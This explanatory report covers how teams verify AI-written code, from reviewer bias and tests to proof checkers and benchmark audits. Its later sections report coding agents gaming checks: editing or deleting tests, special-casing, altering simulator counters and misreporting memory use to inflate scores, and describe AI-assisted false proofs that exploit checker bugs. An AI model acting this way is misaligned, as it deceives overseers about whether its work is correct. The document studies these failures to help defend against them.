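OpenAI's Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code. When Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed, it found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. Its performance also fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computation per review. In normal use, authors made a change after 46% of the comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written ones.

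OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. The gap may exist only because Codex removed its easier mistakes while writing and left the harder ones. An earlier OpenAI reviewer produced the confirmed findings used in the test, so the test set would not include a bug that all these models overlook.

A model is also more lenient when it reviews its own work in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to repair faults in real projects and then rate their own repairs. They used tests to determine which repairs were correct, and measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct repair was rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. This probability was 0.99 when the model rated the repair in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it rated a repair from its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the repair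 in one response. The ratings of incorrect repairs rose most.

Merely telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the effect, so a team can avoid much of it by starting the review in a new session. The 0.99 offers only limited reassurance, though, because separating these repairs was evidently easier than finding the bugs in Yang and colleagues' pull requests.

A fresh session still uses the same model, and there is good evidence from outside programming that this matters. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on solving and checking problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from related models. Checking helped most when the checker came from another model family. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models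 answered questions about medical images, and the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

The results for code are weaker. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 texts and programs written by Claude. One review by Claude in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Only a third of the material was code, and on that third Claude's fresh review scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4's. A more basic limitation is that Claude inserted the errors on instruction, so the experiment can't show whether a model overlooks the mistakes it naturally makes.

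Yang and colleagues compared pools of three reviews on real bugs. Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol found 68.0% of the bugs that had been caught before the merge and 53.6% of those caught after. Three reviews from different models found 66.8% and 52.8%, so mixing models did not help. One reason may be that leading models' mistakes have become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more often among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

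On this evidence, every team should run the review in a fresh session, which is easy to do. A model from a different developer is worth trying, but a team shouldn't treat it as an independent check until they have measured how much the two models' errors overlap on their own code. No choice of reviewer helps much if the task description is ambiguous, because writer and reviewer both rely on it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* that 48 agent-written versions of one program often failed on the same inputs, many of which involved hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

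### Findings that a program can confirm

Adding more reviewers may not settle whether a single finding is true. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that would have let attackers decrypt messages. The flaw didn't exist, but more than 80 agents endorsed it, including some whose job was to argue against it. The paper's general lesson is that running one test can settle a question that models don't settle by arguing.

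A reviewer can make its finding checkable by supplying an input that triggers the fault, or a test that fails because of it. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a library for building chat programs. A pull request changed the function `check_keyboard_type`, which should return "false" for a badly formed keyboard layout. A human reviewer and Codex both noticed that the new code looked inside the first row before checking that there was one. The input `[1]`, a list containing a number instead of a row, would therefore cause an error. The corresponding test calls the function with `[1]` and requires it to return "false". Anyone can run this test on the submitted code and see it fail.

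*WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark for writing tests that expose bugs, requires that the test compiles and that running it exposes the bug. The agent may not change production code or build settings, because it could then introduce a bug and report it as a find.

A test can also fail without revealing a real bug. If a shop deliberately raises its delivery fee from 4 to 5 euros, a test that expects 4 euros will fail even though the new code is right. Or a test may give a function an input that the rest of the program never produces. For such reasons, *PROBE* (2026) requires not only a working demonstration but also evidence that the faulty code is reachable and really misbehaves. Under its rules, a validator also can't reject a finding just because nobody managed to build a demonstration, since some real bugs are hard to reproduce.

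Meta has used language models to write "catching tests", which are meant to fail if a particular change has broken something, on systems with hundreds of millions of lines of code. Each test is for one change, so nobody has to maintain it afterwards (Meta, 2026). In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,126 generated tests. Methods that took the change into account produced four times as many candidate catches as ordinary generated tests, which are supposed to pass. False alarms were still the main difficulty, but sorting the failures with fixed rules and language models reduced the number that people had to examine by 70%. Meta reports that the tests stopped serious failures from reaching users, but people or models still had to decide which test failures were caused by bugs.

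Current reviewers seldom run code on their own. In Yang and colleagues' study, running code made up only about 8% of the reviewers' steps, though it helped in some cases. Opus 5, for example, installed the necessary development tools and showed that a required file was missing from the finished program, a bug that other models missed.

An approval can't be confirmed in the same way. Let *f*(*x*) be what the program does with input *x*, and let *R*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) mean that this is what users need. A finding claims that

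there is an *x* for which *R*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is false.

A single input is enough to establish this, provided everyone agrees on what *R* requires for that input. An approval claims that

*R*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is true for every *x*.

No single run can establish that the payment change never charges a customer twice. The reviewer could write 50 tests for the change, and all of them could pass with the double charge still in the code, because none drops the connection after the shop has taken the money but before it receives the confirmation.

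If the reviewer rejects a change by supplying a failing test, and someone agrees that the test checks for the right behaviour, the team can add it to the validator. The validator will then block the change however unreliable the reviewer is. An approval adds no such test, so its value depends entirely on how rarely the reviewer misses a defect.

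## What deterministic checks can decide about code

A failing test shows what a program does with one input. Other deterministic checks cover many inputs at once, and a proof can cover all of them, but each check decides only a particular property of the code. The weakest checks need only the code, while the strongest also need a precise statement of what the code should do, which can take more work to write than the code.

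### From parser to proof

The table lists the usual checks, roughly from weakest to strongest. A parser reads text according to a language's grammar, a schema lists the fields that a message or data file must contain, and a linter looks for suspicious patterns in code.

| Check | What it takes in | What it decides | Is it sound? | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser or schema | the text of a file or message | whether the text has the required form | yes | anything about behaviour |
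| Type checker | code and its declared types | whether each operation gets the right kind of value | in some languages | which value of that kind is correct |
| Linter | code | whether the code contains a listed pattern | for the pattern, not for the bugs behind it | faults that fit no pattern |
| Static analyser | code, often the whole program | whether general faults, such as division by zero, can occur | a few are | what this program is for |
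| Tests | the program, chosen inputs and expected outputs | whether those outputs are right | only for those inputs | a rule for all inputs |
| Property-based tests | the program and a general rule | whether the rule holds for the inputs that a tool generates | only for those inputs | whatever the rule leaves out |
| Contracts | code with conditions before and after each function | whether the conditions hold, in one run or in all | yes for all runs, if a tool proves them | whatever no condition mentions |
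| Full proof | code, specification and proof | whether the code meets the specification for every input | yes, if the trusted base is right | whether the specification is what users need |

Type checkers vary in how much they guarantee because most languages let a programmer turn off the check for a line or assert a value's type without proof. A coding agent that can't get its program past the type checker may do either, so a team that relies on types should have a linter reject both.

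Static analysers have to choose between missing faults and raising false alarms. Suppose a function divides by the number of days in a subscription. If the analyser can determine that this number comes from a form that accepts only 1 to 365, it can rule out division by zero. If it can't trace the number to its source, it has to raise an alarm to remain sound, even though the code may be fine. Most analysers don't report doubtful cases, for the same reason that OpenAI's reviewer doesn't.

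Tests are weakest against faults that need a rare combination of conditions. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) argues that the most damaging security holes are usually of this kind, so a test campaign or AI attacker that finds nothing has often just not reached the conditions that expose them. In *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027), for example, a coding agent wrote ten policies for a cache, a fast store that must drop old items to make room for new ones. One program could release the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a system or give an attacker a way in. The program compiled, and no test triggered the fault.

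In property-based testing, a tool generates hundreds of inputs to look for one that makes the code break a rule. The tool normally chooses inputs at random, so the same code can pass one run and fail the next. To make the check deterministic, the team has to fix the seed, the number from which the tool derives its random choices. But then the tool tries the same inputs every time, so the team should also run it with fresh seeds outside the merge check.

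Contracts resemble the before-and-after conditions that the SACEM experts wrote by hand in Paris. A program can check its contracts as it runs, which reveals a violation only when one happens, or a tool can try to prove in advance that the program meets them.

### A wrong refund

Suppose a company sells a 30-day subscription for 3,000 cents and refunds the unused part when a customer cancels. The refund should be

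*price* × *days left* / *total days*.

An AI agent writes the function with *days used* in place of *days left*:

| Days used | Days left | Correct refund | Refund in the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |

The parser accepts the function. The type checker does too, because every value is a whole number. If the team gave days used and days left separate types, the type checker would reject code that mixed them up. But someone would have to foresee that mistake, and the code that converts one type to the other could still contain it.

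A linter finds no suspicious pattern. It would report an unused variable if the function also happened to calculate the days left and never used them. A static analyser might warn that the total could be zero, which is a different problem.

A programmer might well choose day 15 for a test, because half of 3,000 is easy to work out. The agent's code returns 1,500 and passes. A test with 10 days left fails, because the code returns 2,000 instead of 1,000.

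The team could also write a general rule that the refund never exceeds the price. The agent's code obeys it for every input, and a tool can prove this. Nobody can use more days than the subscription has, so

*days used* ≤ *total days* ⇒ *price* × *days used* / *total days* ≤ *price*.

The proof is correct, and the customer still gets the wrong amount.

Another rule is that the refund never rises as more days are used. The agent's code breaks this rule almost anywhere a tool tests it. For example, the refund rises from 1,500 cents on day 15 to 1,600 on day 16. The check is effective and takes little effort to write, because its author doesn't have to work out the correct refund for any day.

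But a function that always refunds nothing passes both rules. The team could add rules that a customer who cancels on day 0 gets the full price back and one who cancels on day 30 gets nothing. A function that multiplies the price by the square of the fraction of days remaining would still satisfy all four rules, but it would refund 333 cents instead of 1,000 with 10 days left. Only the complete formula, including how to round fractions of a cent, rules out every wrong function. That formula is about as long as the code, and whoever writes it, including an AI that has misread the task, can confuse the same two quantities.

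### Why no program can decide everything

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no validator can correctly answer every question about every program's behaviour. Suppose a program D could decide, for every program, whether it ever refunds more than the price. Take any program Q and write a new one that first runs Q, discards its output and then refunds twice the price. The new program refunds too much exactly when Q finishes, so D would also decide whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every Q, so D cannot exist. The same argument works for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

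Useful validators are still possible under the theorem. A validator can reject some good programs, as a sound type checker does. It can also require the author to supply a proof, or accept only programs in a language so limited that dangerous behaviour is impossible.

Dwivedula and colleagues use a limited language called Anvil for their cache policies. Anvil has no pointers (direct references to memory), recursion or unbounded loops, and its programs can't reserve memory. Every well-formed Anvil program therefore finishes and can't corrupt or leak memory, whoever wrote it. Engineers write the surrounding code that collects statistics and carries out the policies' decisions.

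The restriction has to suit the task. When the researchers let a model choose only among eight items that an existing policy had already selected, none of its programs was unsafe, but they hardly improved on that policy. With Anvil and a richer set of statistics, the policies cut cache misses by up to half compared with existing ones. Anvil doesn't guarantee that a policy performs well, so the researchers still had to measure performance. It also wouldn't prevent someone from writing the wrong refund formula.

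### A small checker for anyone's proof

In 1996 the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which the supplier of a program has to prove that it is safe. One of their examples was a packet filter, a small program that runs inside an operating system and selects network traffic. It works as follows:

1. The operating system publishes a safety policy, for example that a filter may read only the current packet.
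2. The supplier sends a filter in machine code, together with a proof.
3. The operating system works out from the machine code and its own policy exactly what the proof must show.
4. A small checker goes through the proof step by step. If every step is valid, the filter runs.

The operating system derives the claim to be proved, so the supplier can't substitute an easier one. If an attacker alters the code in transit, either the proof no longer fits and the checker rejects it, or the altered code still satisfies the policy. As with any proof checker, it doesn't matter how the supplier found the proof.

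Proof assistants use the same division of labour. Lean, a programming language for writing both programs and proofs, has many automatic tools that search for proof steps. A much smaller part, the *kernel*, checks every finished proof. The release notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) describe a bug in one of the search tools, `grind`, that made it treat the same number as two different values. In one case `grind` produced a false proof, which the kernel rejected.

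In 2026, AI agents tested this arrangement on a large scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, and the agents wrote the rest, including 29,511 intermediate theorems.

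In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, without a researcher directing them. The agents started from 60 statements and 47 results from the first proof, and submitted their work to a shared main branch, where a grader checked it. The new proof is one-seventh as long as the first.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a larger project. Agents directed by the company's staff proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, in 24 days and 43.1 million lines. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Translating it exposed many small errors and 34 departures from the published record that were more serious, and the team had to resolve them all. Experts had relied on that literature for decades, so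 the kernel evidently checks proofs more strictly than they did.

To check the proof of Fermat's theorem, a reader needs to confirm only that the final statement is the right one and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. They don't have to review all 13 million lines by hand, which nobody could do. Anthropic used a program called comparator to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's community library. If an agent had stated a false intermediate theorem, it would have wasted time trying to prove it, but the error could not have made the final theorem false.

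Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate project to formalise the same theorem, took further precautions. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard compiled the proof, ran the standard checking tool and had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines that remained and found only a convenience tool. The classification of finite simple groups takes more reading, because its statement refers to 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, all of which must be defined correctly.

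Most software has no such short statement. Cryptography is an exception, because mathematicians have often already defined what the code should compute. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) verifies production cryptographic code written in Rust. One tool translates the program into Lean, existing libraries supply the specification, and AI provers write proofs for Lean to check. The translator must also be trusted, because a mistranslation would leave a valid proof about a different program. A payment system has no ready-made definition, and a full description of its prices, discounts, refunds and taxes could be as long as its code.

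### The eBPF verifier

Linux checks packet filters without requiring a proof from the supplier. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system, for example to filter traffic or measure performance. A program called the verifier checks whether each one is safe. It follows the possible paths through the program, tracks the range of values each variable may have, and rejects the program if it might run forever or access memory outside its limits.

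Users wanted to load longer eBPF programs with loops and function calls, so developers had to make the verifier's analysis more sophisticated. The verifier grew from about 2,000 lines in 2014 to over 20,000 a decade later, and some of the new analysis was wrong. A fault disclosed in 2020 made it miscalculate the possible results of 32-bit operations, so it accepted programs that could read and write memory they should not have been able to reach. Another, disclosed in 2023, made it sometimes skip unsafe paths because they resembled paths it had already checked. Attackers could use either fault to gain control of a machine. Many versions of Linux now let only privileged users load eBPF programs by default.

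The eBPF verifier is a deterministic validator, but it has to work out why a program is safe as well as check it, and all the code that does this is part of the trusted base. A proof checker only checks proofs, so the programs that find them don't have to be trusted. AI can write long proofs cheaply, which is making proof checkers practical for more software. Until they are practical for its own software, a team that keeps extending its validator to recognise more kinds of acceptable code can expect faults like those in the eBPF verifier.

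### Where verified programs broke

Even a small checker guarantees only what the proof covers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified programs that keep data consistent across several computers. It found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected each program to the network and disk, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. One of the tool bugs could make the tool report an incorrect program as verified if it was interrupted at the wrong moment.

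A more recent experiment had a similar result. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on it in April 2026. The blogger first removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not give up on code it knew to be verified. The blogger then had Claude attack the program with fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. After 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it had found two problems the proofs didn't cover.

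One fault was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had verified. It accepted a file's declared size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) and ran out of memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. When *n* was close to 2⁶⁴, the limit of what the computer could represent, the sum wrapped round to a tiny number, so the runtime reserved about 23 bytes for far more data. A malicious 156-byte file could trigger this. Lean's developers fixed the runtime fault that month, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026).

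The clean result for lean-zip's own code over 105 million runs is limited evidence that the code is correct, because the fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and memory faults, which Lean's type system prevents in most code even without a proof of correctness. The theorem about compressing and decompressing would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged, so lean-zip also needs its other theorems about the compressed format.

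A compiler can also break a verified program. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Lean users discuss a bug that made compiled programs miscalculate subtractions as simple as `0 - x` with 64-bit numbers. Someone could have proved a refund function correct and then run a compiled version that paid the wrong amount. Ordinary tests of the compiled program would have a good chance of exposing this error.

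Lean can also run compiled code inside a proof to speed up a long calculation, but the proof then depends on the compiler being correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text operation for which Lean's logical definition gave an empty result while the compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two results "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem in a few lines. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, and the list for this one included an extra entry for the compiled calculation. A validator that allows only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

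The most serious faults were in the kernel. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean developers' account of one. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof, made with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. The kernel accepted the proof because it failed to check one part of a definition. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, also accepted it. Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but it had an unrelated bug that the same proof exploited.

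Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug could also make comparator give a wrong result. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits another kernel bug to Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug could not do the same to comparator, because it worked only from inside the process that ran the kernel. By August the developers had fixed several more bugs, including a second that affected comparator.

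Two independent checkers are still much better than one, since a false proof has to exploit a fault in each. People usually expect two checkers not to fail together because their faults are unrelated, but here one proof got past both even though the faults were unrelated. Someone searching for a false proof can target both faults at once, and so can an AI agent rewarded for any proof the checkers accept.

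Many program verifiers send their proof obligations to a solver and accept its answer without using a separate proof checker. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports that a misplaced check in cvc5, a popular solver, could invalidate proofs about cryptographic programs. A team should therefore find out whether its verification tool produces a proof that another program can check.

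### Who may change the checks

A coding agent that can edit the validator can get any change accepted. It may delete a failing test because that is the quickest way to finish the task. Similarly, in cache experiments by Dwivedula and colleagues, four of the ten programs written by the coding agent altered the simulator's internal counters, which they were only supposed to read. In a separate experiment, a model repeatedly revised its policies to raise their scores. Several of the resulting policies, including the best one, reported using 16 bytes of memory per item but used up to 40. The simulator used the reported figure to decide whether the cache was full, so it let in too many items and overstated the policies' success.

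The agent that writes a change should have no control over the tests, specifications, tool settings or permitted assumptions that determine whether that change merges. Thompson's design includes a version of this rule. Later steps can read the finished output of earlier steps but can't alter it, so a model that writes code in the second step can't rewrite the tests from the first.

An ordinary repository is less strict, because GitHub usually takes the instructions for running the checks from the pull request's own version of the files. An agent could pass a required check by keeping its name and removing its contents. To prevent this, a team can store the instructions where the agent has no write access, or require a named person to approve any change to them.

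Agents can safely propose additional tests, as long as these run separately and can't interfere with existing ones. Deleting a test, weakening a rule or adding an exception needs approval from a person who did not ask for the code change. Putting these edits in a separate pull request helps keep reviewers from approving a weaker rule while concentrating on a new feature.

Human approval works only if people read what they approve. Livshits doubts that they will, because many developers who work with AI are used to accepting every change. A readable specification makes checking easier. Livshits describes Astrogator, which expresses the user's request in a formal language simple enough for the user to check, then compares that specification with the generated code. In a trial with 1,260 programs, it verified 83% of the correct ones and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. The trial covered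 only 21 tasks, and a person still has to deal with the programs that Astrogator can't classify.

Somebody also has to be able to change the checks quickly. Darlington's regulator could forbid all changes to the shutdown software, but a team that had frozen its copy of Lean in early July 2026 would have kept a kernel that accepts false proofs. Updating the checker changes the trusted base, so the update should go through the same few people. They should then run the new version on everything the old one accepted, because a false proof may already have been merged.

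## Why wrong code passes the checks

Locking the checks stops a coding agent from weakening them, but the agent can still retry until its code passes. Thompson's design works this way, as do most coding agents. This loop selects code that passes the check. The chance that the code is also correct depends on how often the agent gets the task right and how often the check lets wrong code through.

### The arithmetic of retrying

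Suppose a share *c* of an agent's attempts at a task are correct, and a wrong attempt passes the check with probability *e*. Suppose also that the attempts are independent and that the check accepts all correct code. On each try, the check then accepts a correct change with probability *c* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *c*)*e*. The loop stops at the first acceptance, so the accepted change is correct with probability

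*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*e*).

Take a fairly good check that rejects 95% of wrong attempts, so that *e* = 0.05:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Chance that the accepted change is correct |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0% | 0% |

Every row uses the same check. If all 20 attempts are wrong, the probability that the check accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

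The number of tries doesn't appear in the formula. For a single task, more tries make a merge more likely but don't change the chance that the merged change is correct. Across many tasks, more tries lower the share of merged changes that are correct, because more changes get through on tasks the agent can't do. Suppose a team has 100 tasks. The agent's attempts are correct 20% of the time on half of them and never on the other half, perhaps because the descriptions leave out something essential. With one try per task, the check accepts 14 or 15 changes, of which 10 are correct (69%). With up to 20 tries, it accepts about 82, of which 41 or 42 are correct (51%). The team gets four times as many correct changes and nine times as many wrong ones.

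In this example, a change that passes on the first try is correct 69% of the time. That falls to 33% for a change that passes on the tenth try and 5% for one that passes on the twentieth. A pipeline should therefore record how many tries each change took, so that people can start with the changes that took the most.

Neither assumption holds exactly. A model usually reads the error message from each failure, which can help it write correct code or help it work out what the check looks for. It may also make the same mistake every time, in which case retries let through less than the formula predicts. And checks do reject correct code. If that happens with probability *r*, the accepted change is correct with probability

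*c*(1 − *r*) / (*c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*e*).

If 20% of the code is correct (*c* = 0.2) and 5% of wrong code passes (*e* = 0.05), a check that rejects half of all correct code (*r* = 0.5) lowers the share of passing code that is correct from 83% to 71%. If a test requires wrong behavior, it rejects all correct code (*r* = 1), so any code that passes is wrong.

### Automatic repair before language models

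Researchers were building programs that retried until the tests passed well before language models could write code. One of them, GenProg, made small random changes to a faulty program and kept any version that passed the test suite. Its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 defects.

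For 37 of the 55 defects, no patch gave the right outputs even on the existing tests. Some test scripts had checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. The other 18 defects had patches that gave the right outputs on those tests, but for 16 of these defects, none was correct. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) lists similar results for two related systems. RSRepair had passing but wrong patches for 8 defects and correct patches for 2, while AE had passing but wrong patches for 24 and correct patches for 3.

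Nearly all of these patches deleted functionality. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion. If a feature misbehaves and few tests use it, deleting it is an easy way to pass them. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could only delete functionality. It produced passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, matching or beating the other three systems.

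They then reran GenProg with better tests, including one to expose each wrong patch, and it produced no patches. In the formula, *e* had fallen but *c* was close to zero, because GenProg's small changes could rarely produce a correct repair. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches.

### Security patches that only stop the crash

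Language models write correct code far more often than GenProg did, so *c* is much higher. The evidence on *e* is less encouraging.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and patch security holes without human help. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers checked the submitted patches by hand afterwards, so a patch had to do more than stop the attack and pass the functional tests.

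*SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, ran Claude Code and another patching agent, both with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the 63 vulnerabilities the organisers had planted. Each patched program had to build, survive the input that had crashed it and pass its functional tests. Two experts reviewed the patches that met these conditions and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%) were wrong. Some patches for endless loops only stopped the loop after a fixed number of iterations. Another patch stopped a crash in image software but got the colours at the edges wrong, which no test checked.

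Among the best finalists, about 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' patches were wrong. The more accurate systems tested each patch on several crashing inputs, ran fuzzers on the patched program, or asked a model to reconsider the patch. Two other finalists got 68% and 77% of their patches wrong, mostly in bursts on one or two challenges.

Those were models from early 2025. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested much newer ones on 213 security holes in C and C++ programs. They chose holes whose cause lies away from the place where the program crashes. They also moved each hole into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, so that an agent couldn't simply repeat a fix from its training data. (On an older benchmark, a quarter of the agents' patches were extremely similar to the original developers' patches.) A patch then had to pass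 three increasingly strict checks:

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Also stops related crashes | Also keeps the program's intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

If the last column counts as correct, we can calculate *e* from these figures. Codex failed to produce a correct patch for 40.8% of the tasks. On 38.0% of all tasks, its patch was wrong but stopped the original crash. So the one-crash check passed 93% of Codex's failures, compared with 5% in the example above. The agents could run the crashing input as often as they liked, so this figure already includes the effect of retrying.

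A patch can stop a crash without fixing the fault that caused it, as happened in mruby, a version of the Ruby language. The mruby compiler is supposed to pack a function's arguments into a list when there are 15 or more, but a wrong constant made it sometimes leave 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated a single value as a list and read memory it shouldn't have. An agent added a check at the point of the crash that the value was a list. This stopped the crash, but the compiler still didn't pack the arguments. If the first argument is itself a list, the new check passes and the program uses the wrong data without reporting an error.

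Incomplete guards of this type accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task increased the share of tasks Codex solved only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and all 11 agents that Shen and colleagues tested failed on the same 67 tasks.

Shen and colleagues picked bugs with misleading crashes, so ordinary bugs are often easier. They also required the patched program to behave exactly like their reference repair, which may have ruled out some acceptable alternatives. For everyday changes, *e* is probably well below 93%, but a test suite that mainly tests for the reported failure is a weak check.

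### Benchmark solutions under closer inspection

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the developers fixed it. Its solution passes if it satisfies the tests from the developers' fix, which the model doesn't see.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in the tests. They had a language model write plausible but wrong solutions, then generated new tests to reject the ones that passed. This strengthened the tests for half of the problems. Of 11,041 solutions by the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

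These agents couldn't retry against the tests. If they could, a larger share of the solutions that passed would probably be wrong. But some of the new tests may be too strict. In one problem, the agent had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' fix converted the password to text first. Twenty-five solutions didn't, and failed when a new test supplied a number. Those solutions are wrong only if someone using the software sets a number as the password, a case the problem description didn't mention.

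The AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review solutions without knowing who had written them (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). They reviewed 265 AI solutions that had passed the tests and 47 human solutions that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR adjusted for how strict or inconsistent they were. Even after that adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions.

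That half includes solutions with poor style as well as ones that didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the number that were functionally wrong is smaller. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much of the progress between the later Claude models was in code quality.

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details specific to the developers' own solution. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't ask for. METR, by contrast, had maintainers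 review failed solutions to 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. Faulty tests were probably more common in OpenAI's sample because it consisted of problems that a strong model kept failing.

A model can also pass a faulty test because it already knows what the test checks for, while an equally good programmer without that knowledge would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests depended on a parameter that the description didn't clearly require, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

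OpenAI moved to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew its support for that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. AI investigators identified weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass as the main problem in 4.1% of tasks, and human engineers did so in 9.4%. Yu and colleagues, however, could strengthen SWE-Bench Pro's tests about as often as those of SWE-bench Verified. The two results are compatible if people and models who read a test suite notice only its obvious gaps, while a search for wrong code that passes also finds less obvious ones.

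### Special-casing and editing the tests

The agents discussed so far were mostly trying to solve the task. An agent can also pass by changing the test or by special-casing, writing code that gives the expected answer only for the tested input. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents do this by giving them impossible tasks. They altered tests to contradict the written description, told the agents that the description took priority, and forbade them to edit the tests. Here *r* is 1, so every pass breaks the instructions.

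On SWE-bench tasks with one expected result changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. On tasks where two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The models passed far less often on short programming puzzles, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one changed result. Editing tests accounted for more than 79% of the Claude models' passes on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

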